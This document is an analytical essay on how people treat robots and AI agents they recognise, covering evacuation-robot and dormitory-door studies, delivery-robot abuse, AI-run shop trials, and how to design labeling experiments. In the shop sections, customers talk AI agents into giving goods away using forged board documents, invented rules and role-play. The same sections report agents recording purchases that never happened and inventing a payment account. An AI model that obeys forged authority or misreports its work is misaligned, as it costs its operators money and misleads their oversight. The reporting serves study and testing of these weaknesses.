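Disclosure might raise the failure rate less if the agent could discourage exploitation. Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments by Makovi and colleagues (2025) in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they assumed to be machines. A trading program can refuse to deal again with someone who cheated it, but a robotaxi has fewer options because it must still brake for a driver who has cut it off before.

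## Robots that people obey or mistreat

In the money games, people often took advantage of a machine when they could profit without risk. People seem to show more respect to robots that give directions. In a staged fire in the United States, people followed a guide robot that had gotten lost in front of them a few minutes earlier.

### A guide robot in a staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had 26 people each follow a robot to a conference room. The robot guided half of them badly. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the setup. The robot was brightly colored and carried the words "Emergency Guide Robot", and a hidden researcher controlled it. On some trips it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. While the participant sat behind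 a closed door with a survey and a magazine article, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot, now lit with red LEDs, was pointing its white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the participant had entered through was marked with exit signs and was in a different direction.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it go wrong. With only 13 people in that group, the true rate of following could plausibly be as low as about 75%, but the researchers had expected people to refuse.

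They also tried other kinds of failure on 16 more people. For several participants, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018) pools all 42 volunteers and reports that 27 of the 29 who had seen the robot fail "followed or stood by" it. By subtraction, 14 of the 16 extra participants did so. The pooled figure mixes obedience with hesitation because it counts people who stood next to the robot in a smoky hallway together with those who followed it.

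The main result is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it first appears. Participants had entered through the hallway where the smoke was, so heading for a back exit was reasonable, and some might have done so without a robot. The extra trials include a clearer mistake. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave the way they had come, and some went toward the room even though furniture blocked it. Participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

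Most participants said afterward that they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. Many had not noticed the exit sign because they were looking almost entirely at the robot. When the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they had. These participants inferred their trust from their behavior, so their answers add little evidence beyond the number of people who followed.

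### Participants who know they are safe

Everyone in the staged fire knew they were taking part in a study. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. This may have made people more obedient, since someone who trusts a university to keep its volunteers safe loses nothing by following the robot's directions. In the Lincoln crossing experiment, a similar belief made a few pedestrians bolder, because they counted on the researcher at the switch.

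An online version of the task gives some support to this objection. Wagner and his colleagues had people escape a simulated maze with a robot's help. One group could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. Another group imagined an emergency they would survive only by finding the exit in time. People in the emergency version were 15.1% less likely to follow the robot in the first round. After the robot failed once, decisions to follow it dropped by 50% in the emergency version and by 30% in the bonus version. The imagined threat to life made people more careful about following the robot, so a real one might too.

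Online participants were in no danger either, yet they abandoned a faulty robot far more readily than people who could smell smoke, so a feeling of safety can't be the whole explanation. Wagner suggests that people in an emergency become passive and fixate on the most obvious way out. If he is right, a real fire could produce more obedience than a staged one. Ethics rules prevent researchers from testing this by putting volunteers in real danger.

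The presence of other people also affects whether someone follows a robot. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) reports a virtual evacuation in which a robot either led participants to the exit or pointed them toward another robot farther along the route. Some participants also saw a crowd running the other way. The table gives the share who followed the robot's guidance.

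| Robot's behavior | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Led the way, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Led the way after an earlier mistake | 60% | under 12% |
| Pointed, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Pointed after an earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

The crowd reduced obedience more than the robot's mistake did. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) also describes a simulation in which most people followed the crowd. In the 2016 experiment, each participant met the robot with nobody there to contradict it, which is about the best possible condition for obedience.

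*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) also found high compliance. In the study, 112 people evacuated alone or in groups, and 95% followed the robot to a distant and less familiar exit. A robot with up-to-date information might have a good reason to send people to a farther exit, so this figure measures compliance rather than error.

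People also take cues from each other in an emergency. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* describes a study by Latané and Darley (1968) in which smoke entered a room. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two of the researchers' accomplices who ignored it. Some of what looks like trust in a robot may be the ordinary habit of going along with anyone or anything that seems to know what is happening.

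### A robot at a locked door

For *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot at the card-controlled doors of two Harvard University student dormitories on evenings in March 2016. As people came up to the door, the robot said in a synthesized male voice, "Hello! Would you let me in?" A hidden operator typed its lines, and the people did not know they were in an experiment. Signs at every entrance told residents not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week before the study began, students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

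The experiment had three versions and a total of 72 trials with 108 people. In one version, the robot was inside and the voice asked for help getting out. In another, it was outside and had no stated purpose. In the third, it carried a box of cookies and the branding of Robot Grub, an invented delivery company, and the voice added, "I am making a delivery."

| Version | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
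|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, leaving | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot, entering | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Robot with cookies, entering | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Most people who were alone refused to let the plain robot in. Groups were much more likely to let it in, and so were individuals who thought it was delivering cookies. Booth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between how often individuals helped the robot enter and how often they helped it leave, and they conclude that the two were equally likely. But with 26 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

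In the most quoted finding, someone mentioned in 15 trials that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. But the interviewers asked helpers what "concerns or hesitations" they had felt, and asked people who refused why they had refused. Helpers could answer by listing fears that had not stopped them, while people who refused needed to give only one reason. This difference in wording could have produced some of the apparent link between fearing a bomb and opening the door, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The 13 trials still show that a person can think of a serious danger and do nothing about it. Booth and colleagues suggest that residents may have assumed someone else would deal with the problem, since the buildings had guards and staff.

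Other remarks suggest that some people were not considering security at all. One participant helped the robot only to share a video of it with friends. Harvard SEAS's *automaton we trust* reports that only one person stopped to consider whether the robot was authorized. That person, who was in a group, asked the robot whether it had a card to open the door. The robot did not answer, and the group let it in.

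The laboratory-safety objection applies less here, because nobody had agreed to take part and the researchers gave no assurance of protection. But Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, even though people also hold doors for other people. The closest human figure they found is from a 1999 test of US airports, in which undercover agents followed employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Airports and dormitories differ too much for a direct comparison, but given that figure, a human stranger might have got into the dormitory more often than the robot did.

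### Missing overrides

When people follow a robot without checking it, more of its errors end in harm. Unchecked errors also leave fewer traces, because nobody overrides the robot or complains. Let e be the share of a robot's instructions that are wrong, and c the share of wrong instructions that people catch and override. If people never override a correct instruction, then

override rate = e × c

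rate of errors that people follow = e × (1 − c)

The table applies this to 1,000 instructions from three invented deployments.

| Invented deployment | Wrong instructions | Share caught | Overrides | Errors followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate robot, careful users | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Inaccurate robot, trusting users | 90 | 10% | 9 | 81 |
| Accurate robot, trusting users | 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 |

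The first two logs each contain nine overrides, yet the inaccurate robot misleads people 81 times as often. The accurate robot has the same software in both of its rows. When its users become more trusting, they follow nine times as many of its errors, but overrides fall by 89%, so a manager who judged safety by overrides would report a large improvement.

To tell the cases apart, someone has to check a sample of the instructions that nobody overrode. About 8 in 100 of those instructions would be wrong in the second deployment, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the first. Waiting for accidents would take much longer, because sending a visitor toward a blocked exit usually causes no harm unless there is a fire.

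Complaints can also be scarce. In Booth and colleagues' study, the robot got through the dormitory doors in 37 of the 61 trials in which it tried to enter. The paper describes only one participant who alerted the security guard, and he had not opened the door. A security office that relied on residents' reports would have had one warning and no record of the 37 entries.

People may also doubt a robot without overriding it. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a family healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory. Participants were more likely to follow the robot than the memory, and many did so even when they suspected that the robot had malfunctioned or that a third party had interfered with it. A log of their actions would not have shown these doubts. The researchers saw overtrust at both low and high levels of transparency about how the robot worked.

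Continued use is not a reliable sign of satisfaction either. In the online maze with the cash bonus, people who had followed a bad guide reported trusting it less, but many chose it again because they thought it was better than no guide.

Overrides can also make a robot look worse than it is. In Wagner's virtual evacuation, 75% of people followed a leading robot that had made no earlier mistake, but only 45% did when a crowd ran the other way. If an analyst counted every departure from the robot's route as a correction, the crowd's behavior would sharply raise the robot's apparent error rate.

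Deference to a robot is a reaction effect only if people check the robot less than they would check a human in the same job. If they defer equally to a human security guard, recognizing the robot has not changed their behavior. Override logs would still be a poor measure of errors, for both the robot and the guard.

### Children in a shopping mall

Other people obstruct robots or hit them. In a shopping mall in Japan, researchers saw children insult a robot, repeatedly block its path, and sometimes kick and punch it. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* covers two 2015 studies of the problem. Brščić, Kanda and colleagues studied how the robot could escape, and Nomura and colleagues studied why children mistreated it.

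Over 13 days, the researchers interviewed 23 children who had seriously abused the robot. Most had been curious about how it would react or had enjoyed the abuse. The interviews suggest that a robot's response can be part of the attraction, but they can't show how common abuse was, because the researchers chose the children for having done it. At Harvard, a student in a group kicked a robot that was programmed to back away when bumped, and he looked shocked before laughing.

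An escape maneuver can make a robot's incident record harder to interpret. If a robot leaves whenever children gather around it, its logs will contain fewer incidents with children partly because it spends less time near them. The lower count would be weak evidence of how safe the robot is when a child does reach it.

The kick was the only violence among the 108 people in the dormitory study, a rate of about 0.9%. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 5%. Even near the bottom of that range, at 1 person in 5,000, a robot that passes 1,000 people a day on a busy sidewalk would be kicked about once every five days.

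A single bad encounter can also destroy a robot that people treat well on average. Strangers carried hitchBOT, a talking robot that hitchhiked, for thousands of miles before someone wrecked it in Philadelphia.

### Delivery robots on American sidewalks

People now encounter small delivery robots every day. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) reports that Americans kicked, tipped and hit them throughout 2026. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded and pounded one, and a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves slamming one onto the pavement, and the video drew nearly 2.5 million views.

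Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, describes a gentler kind of interference. Carolyn Marvin, 78, regularly stood in front of delivery robots she encountered in Philadelphia. She was arrested but says she will do it again.

As with the attacks on robotaxis, these cases don't give a rate, and one determined person such as Marvin can account for many incidents.

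When passersby help fallen robots, records of failed deliveries miss some of the harm people do. In Los Angeles, Jag Gonzalez found a robot lying face down on the sidewalk and set it upright, as he had done for others. The robots can do most tasks on their own but cannot get up after a fall. Suppose people tip over 10 robots in every 1,000 trips and passersby rescue 8 of them in time to finish the delivery. The record would show 2 failures. If the novelty faded and passersby rescued only 4, it would show 6, even though the robots were the same and people tipped them over just as often.

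A robot tipping over counts against its reliability but is not always a safety failure. If it blocks the sidewalk and forces a wheelchair user into the road, it creates a danger even if someone pushed it over. A comparison of navigation software should still separate falls caused by people from other falls, which requires video or sensor data from the moments before the fall.

### The robot's looks and its being AI

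Human operators controlled the robots in both the 2016 fire and the dormitory, so this is not direct evidence of how people respond to AI. People were responding to a machine's body, its signs and what they assumed about it.

The dormitory study is one of the few in which researchers examined whether people treat a robot differently when they believe it is autonomous. Interviewers asked participants whether they thought the robot was acting on its own. Participants' answers were not significantly related to whether they had let it through, although the sample was too small to rule out a large effect. Of those who thought a person was controlling the robot, 61% had spoken to it, compared with 33% of those who thought it was autonomous. Booth and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random, and a conversation with the robot could itself have convinced someone that an operator was listening.

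Giving the robot an apparent purpose mattered much more. The delivery disguise raised the share of individuals who let the robot in from 19% to 76%. The disguise combined branding, cookies and a spoken explanation, so the study doesn't show which of them caused the increase. Any of them might also have helped a human courier get in.

Several participants told Robinette and colleagues that the illuminated sign on the guide robot had made it seem legitimate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' concern that people kept believing in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it fail. The experiment had no human rescuer to compare with the robot, despite the article's headline. Schneier (2016), in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, asks how the robot would compare with a man in a hazmat suit, a woman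 in a business suit or a panicky student. A plain illuminated arrow would be another useful comparison. If people followed it just as often, the fact that the guide was a robot would explain very little of their behavior.

*Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda, argues that a robot's humanlike body invites a kind of trust that people would not give to a robot arm in a car factory. But *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) calls the influence of a robot's human likeness on people in an evacuation "speculative", along with the influence of their attitudes toward automation.

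The evidence on mistreatment has the same gap. The Sacramento video's caption, "Protecting the world from AI", is the clearest sign in any of these cases that AI itself was the target. But it was written for an audience, and the men might have smashed a rental scooter if that had drawn as many views. To find out how much of the abuse is a reaction to AI, researchers could leave scooters, remote-controlled carts with a visible operator, and autonomous robots on the same streets for the same number of hours, then count how often people damage each.

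## AI agents that trade with people who know what they are

Customers can try to talk an AI agent that sets prices and orders stock out of its money and goods, whereas people who tip over a delivery robot rarely gain anything from it. As in the money games, people can profit at a machine's expense, but here they have to persuade it first. Since 2025, Andon Labs, a startup that tests whether AI agents can run real businesses, has set up several small shops whose customers knew that AI was in charge.

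### A shop in Anthropic's office

The best-known of these shops opened in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop's first month or so, in the spring of 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for checkout. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius was told to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the workplace chat program Slack.

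The customers were Anthropic employees, who "immediately tried to get it to misbehave". Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but employees easily talked it into lowering prices. They got numerous discount codes from it, and others then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee had first asked for a cube as a joke, and when others wanted them too, Claudius quoted prices without checking what the metal cost. The shop's steepest drop in value came from buying cubes that it then sold at a loss.

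Some failures had nothing to do with hostile customers. One person offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Employees started testing Claudius before they had seen how it behaved, which suggests a reaction effect. Later requests were probably partly a conduct effect, since anyone who had seen a colleague get a discount knew that asking worked.

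### Fixes, and customers who lost interest

Anthropic's December follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a more successful shop. Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, showed it what it had paid for each item, and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. After Seymour Cash arrived, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items.

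Those figures make the new chief executive look more effective than it was. Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item rather than part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour Cash, and gives more credit to the compulsory checks.

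Anthropic also mentions that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. That matters because

number of discounts = number of requests × share granted

Anthropic reports an 80% fall in discounts but not how the number of requests changed, so the improvement could be due to the software, the customers or both. If employees asked as often as before, the share of requests that Claudius granted fell by 80%. If they asked half as often, the share fell by 60%. If they asked 80% less often, the share didn't change, and Claudius was as easy to persuade as at the start.

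Other tricks still worked on the agents. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee made an unsupported claim about a staff vote, and Claudius then announced that a human colleague was the new chief executive.

After many months, the employees' attempts slowed down. Anthropic thought the novelty might be wearing off, so it looked for new testers.

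### Seventy journalists

An AI agent called Claudius ran a shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025. According to the newspaper's account, republished by To Vima, Claudius kept to the rules while only a handful of people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a giveaway meant to last a day. Another cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, all of which went to staff for free. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

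After a week, Anthropic brought in the improved version with Seymour Cash. The new version turned down price cuts for a while. Then the reporter who had sent the 140 messages came back with forged corporate documents stating that the board had suspended the chief executive's powers. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

The two versions faced different tests, because the journalists had practice by the second week. That practice may have made the fixes look worse than they were, whereas customers' boredom in Anthropic's office made them look better. Anthropic and Andon Labs also think that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as messages accumulated. If so, a chat full of hostile customers can make an agent fail when the same number of attempts spread over a year might not.

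### Trials in 2026

A later agent, Andon Labs' Vendo, was harder to fool. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break Vendo, whose job was to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to order firearms or marijuana, and it rejected a letter from the conference hotel that one editor had forged using Claude.

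Vendo couldn't handle dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies barely arrived in time. A count of successful tricks would not include this failure, even though people who flood an agent with requests to see what happens can help cause it.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a public shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Customers ask for prices and pay by speaking to Luna on a telephone. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a man who came to test Luna's limits. He tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and find out the shop's profit margins, but failed at both. NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* reports that the shop's first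 customer said he might make a video about his visit, and Luna gave him a sweatshirt worth about $70. When an NBC reporter asked for a similar favor, Luna refused. A human shopkeeper might also trade a sweatshirt for publicity, so it isn't clear that the first customer exploited Luna.

### What the losses measure

By late April, Andon Market had lost $13,000, more than ten times the newsroom shop's deficit. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times article, describes rent of $7,500 a month, staff wages, too many candles, and 1,000 toilet seat covers that Luna ordered for the staff bathroom and then put on sale. It mentions no customer who tricked the agent. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a local news report that the shop had no customers and was still losing money fast. A shop's total loss therefore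 shows little about how badly people treated the agent. An analyst would have to separate losses on goods that customers talked the agent out of from losses due to bad purchases and overheads.

Even the goods that customers got for free are hard to value. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. One agent offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 in a promotion. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs calls this a direct loss of $49,000, but the agent later asked the company for guidance and canceled orders from the promotion. At one site, people impersonated an Andon Labs employee and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a person had to approve every purchase. Counting what the agents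 promised therefore gives much larger losses than counting what customers received, but the promises are better evidence of how the agents would behave without a human check.

The customers were also unusual. On most days, people at each site tried several times to fool the agent, and Andon Labs concedes that relying on them may "sacrifice some realism". The newsroom refrigerator had no lock, only a makeshift camera, so a journalist who just wanted a free soda could have taken one. The reporter who spent hours and 140 messages on the agent wanted to see what would happen and had a story to write.

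Some people were also unusually helpful. A colleague warned the agents about the onion law, and another told Claudius that the $10 an hour it was offering for a security guard was below California's minimum wage. Andon Labs found that reminders about profit from well-meaning customers helped keep its agents on track. This help reduced the losses, and an ordinary customer would have no reason to save a shop from its own bad deals.

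None of these trials tested a human shopkeeper with the same customers, or the same agent with customers who thought it was a person. A new employee might also have obeyed forged board minutes from a colleague, but would very likely not have sold a truck for a dollar. Without these comparisons, we can't tell from the losses how much of the hostility came from recognizing AI rather than from a game that everyone in the office had joined.

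One successful trick can also change the price for everyone. After a journalist got Claudius to stop charging, the next customer could take a free snack without tricking it. The bias formula assumes that each encounter's outcome depends on that counterpart's own behavior, and that assumption fails here. An analyst could count the whole giveaway as the result of one hostile encounter, or track the agent's state and treat "prices already at zero" as a separate condition.

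Incident records omit most of these details. The AI Incident Database lists AI as the main cause of the newsroom losses and labels them "unintentional", a label that fits the agent's conduct but not the journalists'. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a separate incident monitor, does mention manipulation. It covers both the newsroom trial and the one in Anthropic's office, so anyone who merges the two databases could count the newsroom trial twice.

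### Testers, opportunists and organized adversaries

Most people in these trials are *curious testers*, who want to find out what the agent will do. They often spend far more effort than the prize is worth, and they tell others what they found, so their successes are likely to end up in reports. They are most numerous when an agent is new. There will be fewer testers per agent as agents become common, although a new model or location can bring them back.

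An *opportunist* comes to buy something and takes an unfair advantage if doing so looks easy. The employees who reused other people's discounts behaved this way. Opportunists become more common as word spreads about which requests work and as the goods become more valuable, and they give up when the agent starts to refuse.

An *organized adversary* defrauds agents for a living, and none appeared in any of these trials. Such a group can develop one trick and use it on every agent with the same weakness. Suppose the trick costs C to develop, works on a share q of N similar agents, and yields V each time. It pays if

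N × q × V > C

If a group had to spend $20,000 to develop a fraud that worked 10% of the time and made $1,000 per success, it would expect to make only $100 from a single vending machine and would leave it alone. It would break even at 200 machines. At 10,000, it would take in $1 million, unless the operator noticed and fixed the flaw first. A trial with one machine therefore can't attract this kind of attacker, however long it runs. Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that it was opening up its platform, and Anthropic warned in its first report that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. Fraud becomes more worthwhile when there are more machines and when they share a weakness.

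The invented figures below show how this affects an estimate. The software is the same in every row. On average, a tester costs the shop $1, an opportunist $2 and an organized adversary $500.

| Invented setting, per 1,000 encounters | Testers | Opportunists | Organized adversaries | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office trial | 300 | 50 | 0 | $400 |
| One shop with ordinary customers | 20 | 50 | 0 | $120 |
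| The same agent in thousands of shops | 5 | 100 | 2 | $1,205 |

The loss estimated from the office trial is more than three times what the first ordinary shop would suffer, but only a third of the loss once the agent is widespread. In the last row, two encounters in 1,000 cause most of the loss. These are also the least likely to be reported, because a fraudster who finds a weakness has a strong reason to keep it secret.

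The trials are still useful for finding weaknesses. A fraudster could use the same forged documents as a journalist, and a developer who sees the forgeries succeed can fix the problem before much money is at stake. But the 2025 agents ran on models that are now out of date, so their losses are a poor guide to how much current agents would concede.

### Websites that recognize an agent

When an agent shops on the web for its user, the counterpart is often a website rather than a person. Many sites already adjust their pages to the visitor's language or device, and a site that can tell an AI agent from a person can also send the agent content that people don't see. An opportunistic retailer might show it a higher price, and an organized adversary might send text meant to mislead it. Once the site's operator has set this up, it applies to every agent the site recognizes, and it doesn't fade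 with familiarity as human curiosity does.

An ordinary safety test can miss the harm such a site causes. Suppose 1 in 500 of the pages an agent visits comes from a site that shows a misleading version to agents it recognizes, and the agent does something harmful on 20% of those pages. In use, it will do something harmful on 4 of every 10,000 visits. If its developer tests it from an internet address that sites don't associate with AI agents, the sites send their normal pages and the test records no failures of this kind. Tests on saved copies of web pages also miss these failures if the copies came from an ordinary browser.

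The difference can also favor the agent. A store that wants agents' business might send them a simpler page with clearly stated prices, so the agents would make fewer mistakes in use than in the test. Other sites may block agents altogether, which leaves users with unfinished tasks but removes some risky encounters from the record.

A site that recognizes an AI agent may show it a different page than it shows people, which can also mislead investigators. If a user complains that an agent bought the wrong thing, an engineer may open the page in a normal browser, find nothing unusual and conclude that the agent misread it. To find out whether the site or the agent was at fault, the engineer needs a copy of the page as the agent received it.

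## How to test for the effect, and what labeling rules allow

An engineer can check whether a website treats AI agents differently by loading the same page twice, once as an agent and once as an ordinary visitor. The equivalent test with people compares those who recognize a system as AI with those who deal with the same system without recognizing it. Field data rarely contain both groups, so researchers have to create them. But for chatbots, the law now often requires that people be told they are dealing with AI.

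### Assigning the label at random

The most direct test is to run the same software on all the systems and label some of them at random. According to Highways Magazine, Volvo's Erik Coelingh said in 2016 that it would be scientifically interesting to run both marked and unmarked self-driving cars and see whether other road users reacted differently. Random assignment makes the two groups of cars alike on average in everything else, including streets and weather, so any difference beyond chance comes from the label.

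An operator could reassign the labels each day with magnetic panels, which are quicker to change than the wrap on the Maryland car. The analysis would still need the design-effect correction for drivers who share the same traffic.

Removing a robotaxi's lettering leaves the sensors and the empty driver's seat, so drivers can still recognize it. Suppose that recognizing a robotaxi makes drivers 30% less likely to hit it from behind, and that 90% of drivers recognize the marked cars and 60% the unmarked ones. The marked cars would be hit from behind 0.73 times as often as cars that nobody recognizes, and the unmarked cars 0.82 times as often. A trial comparing the two would therefore find that the marked cars were hit only 11% less often. The trial would work better with cars that otherwise look ordinary.

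A label on one car can also affect what happens to another, as the Delft experiment suggested. If a driver lets a marked robotaxi pass and then cuts in front of an unmarked one, the marked group has one fewer cut-in and the unmarked group has one more, which exaggerates the effect. Labeling either all or none of the robotaxis in each district would reduce this problem, but a city has few districts to compare.

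### Sham labels and lamps

Even in a randomized trial, people may be reacting to an odd-looking car rather than to AI. Jenness and colleagues suggest further research with unusual markings that have nothing to do with automation. A trial could compare a plain car, a car labeled as self-driving, and a car with a sham label that looks equally odd. Comparing reactions to the sham and plain cars would measure the effect of oddness, and comparing reactions to the self-driving and sham labels would measure the effect of the message. A mapping company's lettering and roof equipment would make a good sham for a robotaxi, because people would also expect a mapping car to film them.

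A good sham is hard to find because it must look as odd as the self-driving label without carrying a message that itself affects how people drive. A driving-school sign, for example, would probably make other drivers leave extra room. Researchers could first measure how long people look at each candidate and discard any that attract much more or less attention than the self-driving label.

An indicator that switches on and off keeps the car's appearance almost constant, but in Maryland the words "self-driving" stayed on the car even when the sign read OFF. A small lamp on an otherwise ordinary car avoids this problem because nothing identifies the car as automated when the lamp is off.

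Whether the lamp is lit must not depend on who is driving, however. If it lights only when software is in control, any difference between trips with the lamp on and off could be due to the driver instead of the lamp. To isolate the reaction to the lamp, researchers need trips on which software drives with the lamp off. They would also need a sham lamp of another color to rule out the possibility that people would react the same way to any unfamiliar light.

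### Asking people what they noticed

When some people miss the label and others recognize the system without it, a trial measures the effect of the label, which is smaller than the effect of recognition. Researchers who survey people in both groups can correct for this:

effect of recognition = (outcome with label − outcome without) / (share who recognize the system with label − share without)

In the robotaxi example, this is (0.73 − 0.82) / (0.9 − 0.6), or −0.30, which recovers the 30% reduction. The correction assumes that the label has an effect only by helping people recognize the system. If large lettering also distracts drivers who never work out what it means, the result will be wrong.

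Random labels are needed because people who notice the AI differ in other ways from people who don't. Attentive drivers are more likely to notice a robotaxi and less likely to hit anything, so comparing drivers who noticed with drivers who didn't would make recognition look safer than it is.

People's answers are also unreliable. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, participants remembered a label they had never seen. An interviewer should therefore begin with an open question about what the person noticed, and mention automation only afterward. After a crash, a driver may also have a legal reason to claim she was watching the other car closely.

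### Following one place as people get used to AI

Researchers could count how often drivers cut in front of robotaxis at the same intersections every few months as a city's fleet grows. A rise might mean that drivers are becoming bolder, but it could also result from a software update that changed how the cars behave, or from different people using the road.

Keeping a randomly chosen unlabeled group throughout the study would largely solve this. An update reaches labeled and unlabeled cars alike, so if the gap between them changes, people's reactions are the more likely cause. Taking measurements in a second city, where robotaxis arrive later, would help separate what people learn on the street from what they learn in the news.

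### Who started the encounter, and simulated counterparts

An operator that can't remove its labels can still record who started each encounter. Trained reviewers would note whether the person or the system first forced the other to respond, both for every incident and for a sample of harmless encounters. An analyst could then calculate how often the system fails when someone cuts in front of it and how often it fails after changing lanes itself. These rates are separate values of h(b) in the bias formula, and with them the analyst would no longer mistake a change in how often people cut in for a change in the software.

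The records would not show why people cut in, so they can't isolate a reaction to AI. It can also be hard to tell who started an encounter. If a robotaxi brakes for no apparent reason and the car behind hits it, both contributed. Reviewers should work from video, since a company may favor its own car in a written account.

Analysts should not simply discard incidents that other people started. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that people expect automated cars to start fewer crashes and also to avoid crashes that others start. The researchers all work for Waymo, but this standard is demanding for Waymo too, because it makes the company partly responsible for how its cars respond to reckless drivers.

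Simulation can test the same software against different human behavior. Researchers would build one set of simulated drivers from recorded encounters with recognizable automated cars and another from encounters between human drivers, then run the software against both. The difference in failure rates estimates the bias. A simulation can also repeat rare behavior millions of times, or test how the software would perform if drivers were no longer cautious around automated cars.

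The simulated drivers are limited by the recordings used to build them. If the recordings were made before anyone discovered that traffic cones trap a Waymo, no simulated person would use one. A recording of someone cutting in front of a hesitant car doesn't show what she would do in front of an assertive one. Researchers can test their models by using them to predict encounters recorded later, but a model that predicts ordinary driving well may still miss the unusual behavior that causes crashes.

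### How many miles a crash trial needs

Scanlon and colleagues recommend in the same paper that researchers publish a power analysis before much data has accumulated. A power analysis calculates how much data a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Publishing it early makes it harder for researchers to wait for a favorable result and report only that.

Front-to-rear injury crashes are a natural choice for a trial of markings, because Waymo's record improves least on them. In the release covering driving through March 2026, Waymo lists 73 of these crashes in 220.6 million miles, or 0.33 per million. Suppose a company marks a random half of its fleet, both halves drive the same distance, and one half's true crash rate is 30% lower than the other's. If the crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the half with the higher rate needs about this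 many:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

Here r is the lower rate divided by the higher one, 0.7 in this case. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The result is

n = 7.84 × 2.43 / 0.127 ≈ 150 crashes

At 0.33 crashes per million miles, that takes about 450 million miles in each half of the fleet. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles from April through June 2026. At that pace, the trial would last about four and a half years. A growing fleet would finish sooner, but the software and people's familiarity with the cars would still change during the trial.

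| True difference between the halves | Crashes needed in the higher-rate half | Miles needed in each half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 150 million |
| 30% | 150 | 450 million |
| 20% | 355 | 1.1 billion |
| 10% | 1,490 | 4.5 billion |

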